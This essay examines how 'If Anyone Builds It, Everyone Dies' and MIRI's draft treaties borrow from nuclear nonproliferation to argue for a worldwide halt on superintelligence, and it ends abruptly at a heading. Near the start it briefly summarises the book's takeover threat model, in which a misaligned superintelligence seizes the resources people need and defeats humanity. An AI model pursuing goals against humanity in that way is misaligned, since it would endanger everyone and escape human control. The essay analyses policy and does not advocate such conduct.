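# Nuclear nonproliferation as a precedent for halting superintelligence in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

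## The book, the halt it calls for, and how nuclear weapons are controlled

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at all cognitive tasks. They want governments to ban the development of ASI worldwide and enforce the ban. One of their main reasons for thinking this is achievable is how states have dealt with nuclear weapons since 1945.

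Both authors belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, of which Soares is president. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under another name, to speed up the creation of smarter-than-human AI. By MIRI's account, Yudkowsky realized within about three years that such a system's values might not match human ones, and the institute turned to this problem, which researchers now call the alignment problem. Around 2020, its leaders grew pessimistic that they or the rest of the field would solve it in time. Since 2023, MIRI has spent much of its effort telling the public and governments this, and it now wants AI development to stop altogether until somebody has solved alignment.

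The book's thesis is that if any company or group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) begins the argument with how AI is made. Engineers start with billions of random numbers and let an automated process adjust them until the outputs are good, rather than writing the system's behaviour line by line. Nobody can read the finished numbers well enough to predict what the system will do in a new situation. Training rewards behaviour that looks right during training, which is not the same as installing a particular goal. Similarly, evolution gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar meant energy, but humans later invented sucralose, which has none. The book argues that a superintelligence would pursue whatever goals it ended up with, take the resources people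 need to live, and win the conflict that followed.

A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. A reader who doubts the thesis can still ask whether nuclear control is a good model for acting on it.

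Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis also implies that a ban must be worldwide. They expect a superintelligence to be dangerous whatever its owner intends, and they expect the danger to cross borders, so a country that abstains is not protected if another builds one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. In an online answer to readers, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that some government may misjudge the danger and continue. They therefore want monitoring, and enforcement by military force if nothing else works.

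### What the halt would forbid

Yudkowsky and Soares published an example of the treaty they have in mind, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website. They warn that they are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law. The proposal by Scher and colleagues in MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which followed in November 2025, is a fuller version with many of the same articles.

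In both texts, each party promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence by any means, and to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. Each also promises not to permit activities that "materially advance" toward it. The drafters added this promise because nobody knows at what point further progress would produce superintelligence.

Both drafts legally define superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test for. The limits therefore apply to the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a computer performs while training an AI, which inspectors can count. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance and accept monitoring, and smaller runs would remain unrestricted. Anyone holding AI chips with more combined capacity than 16 Nvidia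 H100 data-centre chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared facility open to inspection. Anyone who trained an AI beyond the limits without authorisation would legally count as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their stated purpose.

The two drafts differ mostly in who runs the system. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a new International Superintelligence Agency, whose executive council would have 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. Scher and colleagues start with a council of two, the United States and China, and let it grow. They argue that these two countries do most frontier AI development and have the influence to bring others in.

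The halt is meant to be temporary, though it might last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it when alignment research has a years-long record of success, experts agree that the methods work, and controls on misuse are strong. Such criteria would be unusual. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms control and environmental treaties, including the main nuclear ones, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly have rules for a single state's withdrawal instead.

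### What a bomb needs

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a nucleus of the right kind absorbs a neutron, it splits, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If enough of the material is packed closely together, each split causes more than one other, and the reaction grows fast enough to explode. In practice, weapon makers use highly enriched uranium or plutonium separated from reactor fuel. Arms control specialists call these fissile material, and nobody can build a nuclear weapon without one or the other.

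Neither highly enriched uranium nor plutonium occurs in nature in usable form. Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, which can. The two are chemically almost identical, so enrichment plants separate them by their slight difference in mass. Plants usually turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, where the heavier molecules drift outward. Long chains of centrifuges raise the share of uranium-235 a little at a time. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and weapons usually need about 90 percent. The same machines can make both, and most of the effort needed to reach weapons grade has already been spent by the time uranium reaches reactor grade.

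Plutonium is made in reactors, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. To extract it, workers dissolve the used fuel in acid and separate the plutonium chemically, a process called reprocessing. The fuel is so radioactive that they have to do this remotely, behind heavy shielding. As a rule of thumb, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, considers a bomb possible with 8 kilograms of plutonium, or with highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

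The material matters so much because the knowledge spread early. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at Longview Philanthropy, wrote in the magazine Asterisk in 2023 that the know-how for building the bomb did not stay secret for long, and that even countries of modest means proved capable of building one. Highly enriched uranium and plutonium remained scarce. They are produced in a limited number of large, specialised plants, where governments and inspectors concentrate their attention.

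### The treaty, the inspectors and the exporters

The central agreement is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). It opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, and its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) join as nuclear-weapon states, and every other country joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

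The bargain between the two classes has three parts. First, to prevent new nuclear powers, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over weapons or help others make them, and all other states promise not to make or acquire them and to accept inspection. Second, in exchange, all parties may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, such as electricity, and those who have it are to help those who do not. Third, the parties undertake to "pursue negotiations in good faith" toward ending the arms race and toward disarmament. Robichaud points out that this last promise has no timeline.

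A party may withdraw by giving three months' notice and naming the extraordinary events that led to its decision. North Korea announced its withdrawal, but Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise this as legitimate. The parties also hold regular review conferences. At the eleventh, in April and May 2026, delegates declared general support for the three parts of the bargain but failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

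The usual count of NPT parties is 191, which includes North Korea. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the five that the treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never officially confirmed that it has them. South Africa is the only other state to have built them, and it dismantled its six warheads in 1989. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up Soviet nuclear weapons that were left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up.

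The NPT leaves inspection procedures to agreements that each non-nuclear-weapon state negotiates with the IAEA, which had been operating since 1957. The inspections and other checks, known as safeguards, work much like an audit. A state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and keeps accounts of what enters and leaves. Inspectors visit, take their own measurements, compare them with the accounts, and leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. If material is missing and the state cannot explain why, the agency's board can take the matter to the UN Security Council.

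These basic safeguards are good at showing whether declared material has gone missing, but they are much weaker against a state that hides some of its facilities. After discovering secret nuclear work in several countries in the 1990s, the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and quicker access. It applies only in states that choose to accept it, about 140 of them when Robichaud wrote. The rules also do not forbid enrichment or reprocessing as such, so a state may run its own plants under inspection and come close to having a weapon without violating its commitments.

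Export controls limit the supply of nuclear equipment. After India, which had stayed outside the NPT, tested a nuclear device in 1974, the countries that sold such equipment tightened their rules. They drew up a "trigger list" of items that a supplier should export only if the buyer accepts IAEA safeguards on them. The main exporters also began meeting as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets guidelines for sensitive sales. The guidelines are voluntary, but member governments give them legal force by writing them into domestic law.

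Robichaud heavily emphasizes factors outside these rules. The United States and the Soviet Union offered allies protection on condition that they stayed non-nuclear. Governments have threatened violators with sanctions and occasionally bombed their reactors. Most states have also come to see acquiring the bomb as disreputable.

### Four kinds of agreement

People who cite nuclear weapons as a precedent for AI may mean quite different things. In a speech quoted in MIRI's June 2026 announcement of AI StopWatch, US senator Bernie Sanders raised the idea of a treaty on AI "like we did with nuclear weapons at the height of the Cold War". That could mean the NPT or the limits that Washington and Moscow set on their own arsenals. The founders of OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. The IAEA supervises ongoing nuclear activity, so their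 comparison suggests licensed development rather than a ban.

Nonproliferation means stopping more states from acquiring a weapon that some states already have. The NPT is the standard example. It lets the existing owners keep their weapons, at least for now, and places most of its obligations on everybody else.

Arms control means agreed limits on weapons that the parties hold or could build. The parties are usually rivals, and each accepts a limit because the other does. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) traces the main American and Soviet treaties to the race that preceded them, in which both sides kept deploying larger weapons, more warheads per missile and better defences. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an agreement in 1972 that froze the number of launchers for long-range ballistic missiles. The Anti-Ballistic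 Missile (ABM) Treaty of the same year limited each side to two missile defence sites, later one. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, which still left each country able to destroy the other several times over. New START, a later treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026.

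Disarmament means giving up nuclear weapons entirely. Parties to the NPT promise to negotiate toward it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans the weapons, but no state that has them has joined. South Africa disarmed completely by its own decision, not under a treaty with its rivals.

A pre-emptive ban is an agreement not to make or use something, reached before it enters general service. Scher and colleagues give a non-nuclear example, the 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. Its parties may not use lasers designed to blind people permanently or transfer them to anyone.

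The halt resembles the pre-emptive bans in what it prohibits, since nobody has built a superintelligence and no party, however powerful, would be allowed to. Scher and colleagues also draw this contrast, writing that the NPT contains an existing threat while their agreement is meant to keep one from existing. But the halt would have to apply much earlier in development than the laser protocol does. That protocol covers use and transfer, so a state could test such a weapon in secret without breaking it. The halt would have to cover the training runs and research that come before a superintelligence, because its proponents think a single accidental success would be fatal. It would also interrupt work already under way, since AI companies routinely train models with far more than 10^24 FLOP. Like arms control, it would therefore require the leading countries to give up something they have.

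Most of the mechanisms, however, come from nonproliferation. Like the NPT system, the halt would use declared facilities, inspectors, accounts of a scarce physical input and a refusal to sell that input to outsiders, but the input would be chips instead of fissile material. MIRI's *Summary* of the November 2025 agreement describes its opening article as modelled on Article I of the NPT. The new article is stricter because nuclear-weapon states promise only not to help others get the bomb, whereas parties to the halt would have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop development in countries that had not signed.

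The relationship between the United States and China looks most like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1970s and 1980s. The United States and China would each hold back because the other did, and each would use its own satellites and intelligence services to check on the other.

No single nuclear treaty is a precedent for the whole halt. The record of IAEA inspections is evidence about whether inspectors could keep track of chips, but it is very weak evidence about whether Washington and Beijing would agree to stop. SALT, INF and START are better evidence on that question, and in those agreements Washington and Moscow almost always kept a large part of what they had. Scher and colleagues write that earlier agreements show governments can adopt mechanisms of this sort, but do not guarantee that the mechanisms would work on AI.

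## How the authors use the nuclear precedent

Yudkowsky and Soares make their argument from the nuclear precedent partly in the book, partly in answers to readers on its website, and partly in interviews that Soares gave after publication. This section combines these sources.

1. Governments have restrained a technology in spite of its usefulness. No private company may enrich uranium without government oversight, however much people would like the cheap energy.
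2. After the Second World War, many experts expected a large nuclear war. It never came, because people "worked hard to change tracks".
3. States checked whether others were keeping to their nuclear agreements, and coerced some of those that were not.
4. Leaders do not seek their own destruction. Even North Korea's, who broke international law to get nuclear weapons, have not used them on their enemies.
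5. A halt to superintelligence is therefore possible, as long as leaders understand that it would kill them too.

### How well each step holds up

The uranium example comes from *Can a technology really be stopped?*, one of the answers on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares put it first in a long list of things the United States regulates, including new drugs, house building, broadcasting, childcare and hairdressing, which requires a licence in every state. They think much of this regulation goes too far. In their view, the Food and Drug Administration kills far more people by delaying drugs than it saves by blocking dangerous ones, and regulation "essentially destroyed" the American nuclear power industry. These complaints support their case, because a government that can hold back housing and electricity, which its citizens want, ought to be able to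 hold back something that would kill them.

Most of the examples, though, concern one government and its own citizens. The United States loses nothing to China if American hairdressers need a licence and Chinese ones do not, whereas each government would worry about falling behind in AI. Uranium enrichment is a better example, because rival states do care about each other's enrichment. But companies still enrich uranium commercially under licence, and governments forbid only unsupervised enrichment. The draft treaty would treat medium-sized AI training runs similarly, but it would ban larger ones outright. The United States also nearly gave up building new nuclear reactors, despite their usefulness, but other countries went on building them.

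The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that more than eighty years have passed since the development of the atomic bomb without the large nuclear war that experts predicted. The authors add that another eighty years before superintelligence "might well be enough". But rival states have owned nuclear weapons for nearly all of the past eighty years without firing them at each other, while the authors need eighty years in which nobody builds superintelligence at all, since they think the first one would kill everyone. The absence of nuclear war is therefore decent evidence that governments can be careful when carelessness would destroy them, but much weaker evidence that they can leave a powerful technology unbuilt.

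The book credits people's efforts, which included treaties, with preventing nuclear war. But fear of retaliation probably contributed a lot, and perhaps luck did too. A halt to superintelligence could not rely on the same fear, because nuclear retaliation requires both sides to have the weapon, and under a halt neither side would have superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties as "some precedent" for states verifying compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 is a poor example because, unlike the nuclear and chemical treaties, it has no inspectors. According to Scher and colleagues, its parties rely on a conference every five years and on non-binding confidence-building measures.

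The authors cite the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent for coercion. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Bateman and Soares, 2025), Soares said he would first make sure that every government sees the danger, then rely on whatever monitoring and penalties the treaty provides. If those failed, he would turn to sabotage like Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's centrifuges, and then to military force as a last resort. The host, Jon Bateman, pointed out that Stuxnet had only delayed Iran's programme and that Israel and the United States had later bombed Iran anyway. Soares replied that one starts with the delaying actions.

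North Korea is an awkward example because it is the best-known failure of the NPT. Its leaders have refrained only from using the bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares think this restraint is enough, because a nuclear weapon protects an owner who never fires it, whereas a superintelligence would kill its owner. A North Korean leader who understood this would have no reason to build a superintelligence. This part of the argument depends more on the differences between AI and nuclear weapons than on their similarities.

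It also depends on how sure leaders are of the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a government that gives AI a 95 percent chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power, and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. They concede that some state might be reckless enough to take that bet, but answer that the real odds are nothing like this. Many people who worry about AI put the odds somewhere between 5 percent and Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate, and Scher and colleagues write that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to motivate a halt. That may be a good reason to sign a treaty, but by Yudkowsky and Soares's own reasoning, a leader who believed the chance was 10 percent could still be tempted to cheat on it.

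In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said that anyone who could control a superintelligence would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the world, and that he could imagine states finding this very attractive. He left aside whether it makes sense to speak of controlling one.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a fallback for a state that misjudges the risk. They argue that if the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all made it clear that they would treat any attempt to build a superintelligence as a threat to their lives, even a leader who disagreed with them would probably not attempt it. This might well work on a small country. It would not work in the same way on the United States or China, since no coalition could coerce either of them like that.

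The conclusion depends on leaders coming to believe the authors, who treat that as an open question. In September 2025, Soares told Bateman that there was not much appetite for a halt, mostly because people had not noticed the issue, although some American elected officials he had talked to were "pretty spooked". Bateman raised problems that would remain even if everyone understood the danger. He said that international talks are extraordinarily painful even over smaller matters such as fishing, and that the talks on cyber operations he had followed very often got stuck on monitoring and enforcement.

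Cold War leaders understood the danger of nuclear war, yet the United States and the Soviet Union spent decades adding warheads. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that extra warheads seemed to bring an advantage, while AI development is "a race to suicide". This is fair if their thesis is right and leaders believe it. Someone who thinks leaders will consider extinction less likely than Yudkowsky and Soares do should expect something more like the Cold War.

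### Possibility, template and forecast

A precedent can serve as proof that something is possible, as a template, or as a forecast. If a critic says that rival governments never agree to limit a powerful technology, one treaty in which they did so refutes the claim. For a template, such as an institution or a clause to copy, it also matters why the original worked and whether the same conditions hold in the new case. A forecast that states will probably control AI because they controlled nuclear weapons needs much more evidence, including a count of the failures.

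Yudkowsky and Soares mostly use precedents to argue that a halt is possible. Soares told Bateman that it is "very precedented for the world to come together", citing the ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were damaging the ozone layer. They also use precedents as templates in their draft treaty. They do not forecast that a halt will happen, which would be hard to do when their conclusion depends on leaders changing their minds.

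Some of the wording is more confident than this. One heading on the book's website reads "This method has worked before". MIRI's 2026 summary of the November 2025 agreement acknowledges that the technology is unprecedented but says the international community "knows how to solve this kind of problem".

Aaron Scher, the first-named author of that agreement, had been more careful. In his August 2025 seminar talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, given shortly before the book came out, Scher (2025) went through the American and Soviet arms control treaties, the NPT, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs. He said that governments had done such things before "to some extent", or had done similar things, but that this did not make the proposal "a super normal thing". He wanted to answer people who think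 that regulating AI development is crazy.

Scher then listed differences between AI and the older cases. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build AI. AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more useful, while a warhead's purpose is clear. People do not yet agree that AI is dangerous. There is also far more money in AI. He put the CFC market at about $10 billion around the time of the Montreal Protocol and Nvidia's stock at $4 trillion, though comparing the size of a market with the value of a company's stock gives only a rough indication. One difference helps his side, because nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over opponents and a misaligned superintelligence would not.

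He also acknowledged weak points in his plan. He called verifying a ban on AI research one of its "big question marks" and said that small data centres would be hard to find. He worried that a treaty might come too late, because once AIs did most of the AI research, inspectors could no longer monitor it by tracking a few thousand people.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Sophia Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Hatz searched academic databases and the web, and excluded works that mentioned the analogy without discussing a nuclear case or theory in any depth. She sorted the 43 works into four groups, covering the early years of nuclear technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules.

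Critics of the analogy say that AI and nuclear technology are too different, because AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, changes fast, and is developed mainly by private companies. Hatz's central finding is that researchers use the comparison for several purposes that do not require the two to be closely alike.

Some writers borrow concepts from nuclear history. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter each other from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. Others look for mistakes to avoid. Toby Ord found that Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bomb, and concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work in the belief that secrecy will give them time for it at the end. Writers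 also use the precedent to make radical ideas for AI respectable. In the 1940s, officials and physicists seriously proposed something equally ambitious, handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international body, although the proposals failed.

This supports the weaker use of the nuclear record, showing that a halt is worth discussing, but gives much less support to using nuclear treaties as a template. Hatz writes that transferring a policy directly does require close similarity, and drafting a treaty by adapting old clauses involves a good deal of direct transfer. Much of the work she reviewed is sceptical of an "IAEA for AI", partly because inspectors would find software harder to track than nuclear material and partly because the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

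Because she deliberately picked works whose authors had already decided to learn something from the nuclear case, her review is a good guide to how people use the analogy, but not to whether their lessons are correct. She also passes on two warnings from the historical studies. Ord notes that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the nuclear case is a sample of one. Both warnings apply to the claim that human effort prevented a nuclear war.

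### Where the articles come from

The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the agreement Scher and colleagues proposed in November 2025 both have fifteen articles on the same subjects in the same order. Scher and colleagues list precedents after each article, and the website's notes name many of the same treaties.

Besides the agreements that control nuclear weapons directly, the drafters rely heavily on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. It bans chemical weapons for great and small powers alike, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out its inspections. The drafters also cite the 2015 Iran deal, in which Iran accepted restrictions on its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief, and a domestic law, the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

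| Article of the draft | Main source | What the source does | Where the draft differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Ban on superintelligence | NPT | Nuclear-weapon states promise not to spread weapons that they keep | Nobody may build one, and parties must not obstruct reasonable efforts to stop outsiders |
| III. New agency | IAEA and OPCW | Both inspect declared sites | The agency's head could tighten technical limits immediately, for up to 30 days |
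| IV. Numerical caps on training | START (1991) | Each superpower cut its deployed warheads to 6,000 | The caps would apply to civilian work by private companies everywhere |
| V. Consolidation of chips | Iran deal (2015) | One country accepted limits on its nuclear programme | Every party would declare and gather its larger chip clusters within 120 days |
| VI. Monitoring of chip factories | INF Treaty (1987) | Inspectors watched the gates of former missile plants for 13 years | Monitors would follow the output of working factories |
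| VIII. Restricted research | US Atomic Energy Act (1946) | The United States made nuclear weapons information secret by default | Parties would ban some research altogether |
| X. Challenge inspections | Chemical Weapons Convention | Any party may request an inspection anywhere in another's territory | The agency's council would have to approve each inspection first |
| XV. Withdrawal | NPT and Chemical Weapons Convention | A party may leave after about three months | Notice is 12 months, and the departing state gives up its large chip clusters |

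The agency would have more power than either of the bodies it is modeled on. IAEA inspectors check a state's accounts against rules that the state has accepted. The head of the new agency could change the rules, such as by lowering a training limit or restricting more kinds of research, and would need the council's confirmation only after thirty days. The drafters want this speed because AI methods improve quickly, so a limit that was safe last year might no longer be safe.

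For numerical caps, the best precedents are treaties that made the parties give up things they already had. START obliged each side to phase out more than four thousand warheads, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. But those treaties limited the weapons themselves, while the draft caps the computation used in training, which is only a stand-in for danger. A closer match in this respect is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons to hinder the development of larger warheads.

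The Iran deal is a weaker match for chip consolidation. It confined Iran's uranium enrichment to a single site for fifteen years, which resembles gathering chips where inspectors can watch them. But in that deal the world's strongest states obtained concessions from one weaker country under sanctions, whereas the draft would impose the same kind of burden on the strongest states themselves. Scher and colleagues mention the Iran deal only when discussing enforcement. For consolidation they rely mainly on START, whose parties told each other the locations of their strategic arms.

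The draft's article on research goes furthest beyond its source. Under the Atomic Energy Act, some information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is classified as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen thought of it. It is unclear whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The act mainly restricts who may have information, whereas the draft would forbid anyone to do, fund, teach or publish certain research. American secrecy was meant to keep an advantage over other countries, but the draft would have rivals agree that none of them should make the discovery.

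Scher and colleagues also cite the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists voluntarily agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. This is a better example of people holding back from research because of its risks, but the scientists themselves supported the restrictions, and many AI researchers would not.

The website's draft has a weaker provision for challenge inspections than its model, the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention allows a requested inspection unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, while the draft requires a majority of the council to approve it.

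Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their withdrawal terms go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. A departing state would spend its twelve months' notice helping inspectors remove its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. The NPT has no such requirement. The authors have in mind North Korea, which left the NPT and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. It is hard to see what would make a great power comply, and the authors suggest some stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut off the other's chips.

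The drafters found a model for almost every article. Even the article permitting military force has some support in the UN Charter and in past attacks on Iran and Iraq. But no treaty has yet combined the strictest features of these models and bound everyone to them.

### What the November 2025 agreement changes

In the website's draft, all parties meet at least once a year in a conference where each has one vote. The November agreement has no such conference, and the United States and China lead a coalition through a council that decides by consensus. Although the council may grow, MIRI's summary says it will "perhaps ultimately" consist of those two. Other countries may recommend amendments, which the council can ignore.

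In the website's draft, a company that reports a medium-sized training run may proceed if the agency does not respond within thirty days. The November agreement instead requires both American and Chinese inspectors to be at the site and approve the run in writing, so each country could stop runs in the other. The two governments would also have to agree on every challenge inspection, and either could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. To compensate, the coalition's technical staff would pass on everything they learned to both governments for use in their own intelligence checks.

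These changes make the proposal less like the IAEA and more like the treaties between Washington and Moscow, in which each side checked the other's compliance itself. But START didn't let the superpowers decide what weapons other countries could have. Under the November agreement, the United States and China would decide what every other member may do with AI. Both would accept the same limits themselves, unlike the nuclear-weapon states in the NPT, but smaller countries might still object to having so little influence over the rules.

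The agreement restricts researchers less than the website's draft, which covers any improvement to the methods behind leading AI models and all research into AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues restrict only work that would "materially advance" toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. They also drop a proposal to monitor the whereabouts of people who have worked in restricted fields, although inspectors could still track where those people work.

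Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China disputes its status. Scher and colleagues propose an arrangement for chips similar to the one that covers Taiwan's nuclear activities. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it has declared that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. This may be the most directly transferable precedent in the document, because the political problem is the same in both cases.

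The authors admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist, writing that as of mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. In its summary, MIRI responds that political will for a policy is often missing "right up until it suddenly isn't", and suggests that a near miss, public pressure or better-informed policymakers could change things quickly.

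Scher and colleagues sketch a six-stage path, which they present as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels, exchange annual confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems, and warn each other of major training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits, test ways of verifying them, and conclude the full agreement. The last two stages are for solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then building it safely.

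Scher and colleagues defend this gradual approach by arguing that arms control has historically worked that way. Yudkowsky and Soares, in a note to their own draft, advise against taking smaller steps first because they think the situation is already out of hand. The nuclear record gives them some reason to worry about the pace, since the talks that led to START took nine years, on and off, even though both governments already agreed the weapons were dangerous.

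## How far nonproliferation worked, and how much failure a halt could survive

Nuclear history can support the halt only if nonproliferation worked. Yudkowsky and Soares make a fairly modest claim about this in a note to the draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. They write that people generally credit the NPT with keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been. Nobody can observe how many there would have been without the NPT, but the expectations of well-informed people before it existed give some idea.

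### The forecasts of 1963

In March 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had nuclear weapons. When asked that month about the stalled talks on a nuclear test ban, President Kennedy said there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, "unless we are successful" (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He then mentioned 25 as a possibility.

He was far off. There were six nuclear powers in 1970, after China tested a bomb in 1964 and Israel secretly built one in 1967. There were seven in 1975 if India's 1974 test counts. Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa followed, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons. Only ten countries have ever built the bomb, fewer than the lower of his two figures for 1975.

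But Kennedy made his forecast conditional on failure, and he was arguing for a test ban, which gave him a reason to stress the danger. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban that summer. His forecast may not have come true because the policy succeeded or because he had exaggerated the problem.

His figures came from a secret memorandum that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a month earlier. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) reviews this and other declassified American estimates. McNamara thought that eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He expected many others to follow as the cost fell by 50 to 80 percent. China and Israel had the bomb by 1973, India tested a device a year later, and South Africa built its weapons after that. Sweden, Australia,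 Japan and Germany never built any.

McNamara also estimated how soon each country could test a bomb and how much it wanted one. He thought Canada could test one within one or two years, sooner than any country except China, but he rated its motivation very low. Motivation turned out to be the better predictor of which countries built a bomb. Apart from France, which already had one, he rated only China, Israel and Egypt above "moderate". China and Israel went on to build bombs, while Egypt asked both the Soviet Union and China for nuclear weapons, was turned down, and gave up after losing the 1967 war with Israel. McNamara rated India's motivation low but dependent on what China did, and China tested its first bomb the following year. Neither Pakistan nor North Korea appears in his table.

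Robichaud, in Asterisk, cites a survey of classified and academic forecasts from 1949 to 1964, nearly all of which treated the spread of the bomb as inevitable. After India's test, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) named ten more countries that had the potential and the incentives to follow, but only three countries have built the bomb since. Forecasts could also be too optimistic. In 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one within months.

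### Where the regime failed

Besides the five nuclear states that the NPT recognises, Israel, India, Pakistan and South Africa also built nuclear weapons, but not all of these cases are failures of the treaty. Israel had its bomb before the NPT opened for signature. India and Pakistan never joined, so they broke no promise under it, although India made its device in facilities that were supposed to be peaceful. South Africa joined only after it had built and dismantled its weapons.

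North Korea is the clearest failure. It joined the treaty in 1985, and in the early 1990s the IAEA discovered that it had secretly extracted plutonium. It announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended the announcement during talks, and left in January 2003, arguing that it had already served most of its three months' notice in 1993. It first tested a bomb in 2006. Defenders of the treaty can point out that this was 21 years after North Korea joined, even though its leaders badly wanted the bomb.

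Iraq, Libya and Syria ran illicit nuclear programmes while members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but did not finish them. *On Treaties, Nuclear Weapons, and AI*, a 2025 LessWrong essay by the pseudonymous writer DAL, discusses this record. DAL's best argument for the regime is that it has technically never failed, because no state has built nuclear weapons while a member. DAL's best argument against it is that this depends on a technicality, and that the number of nuclear states has still risen. DAL concludes that the regime has blunted proliferation compared with what people expected in the 1960s, but has not stopped it.

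### Why most states stayed out

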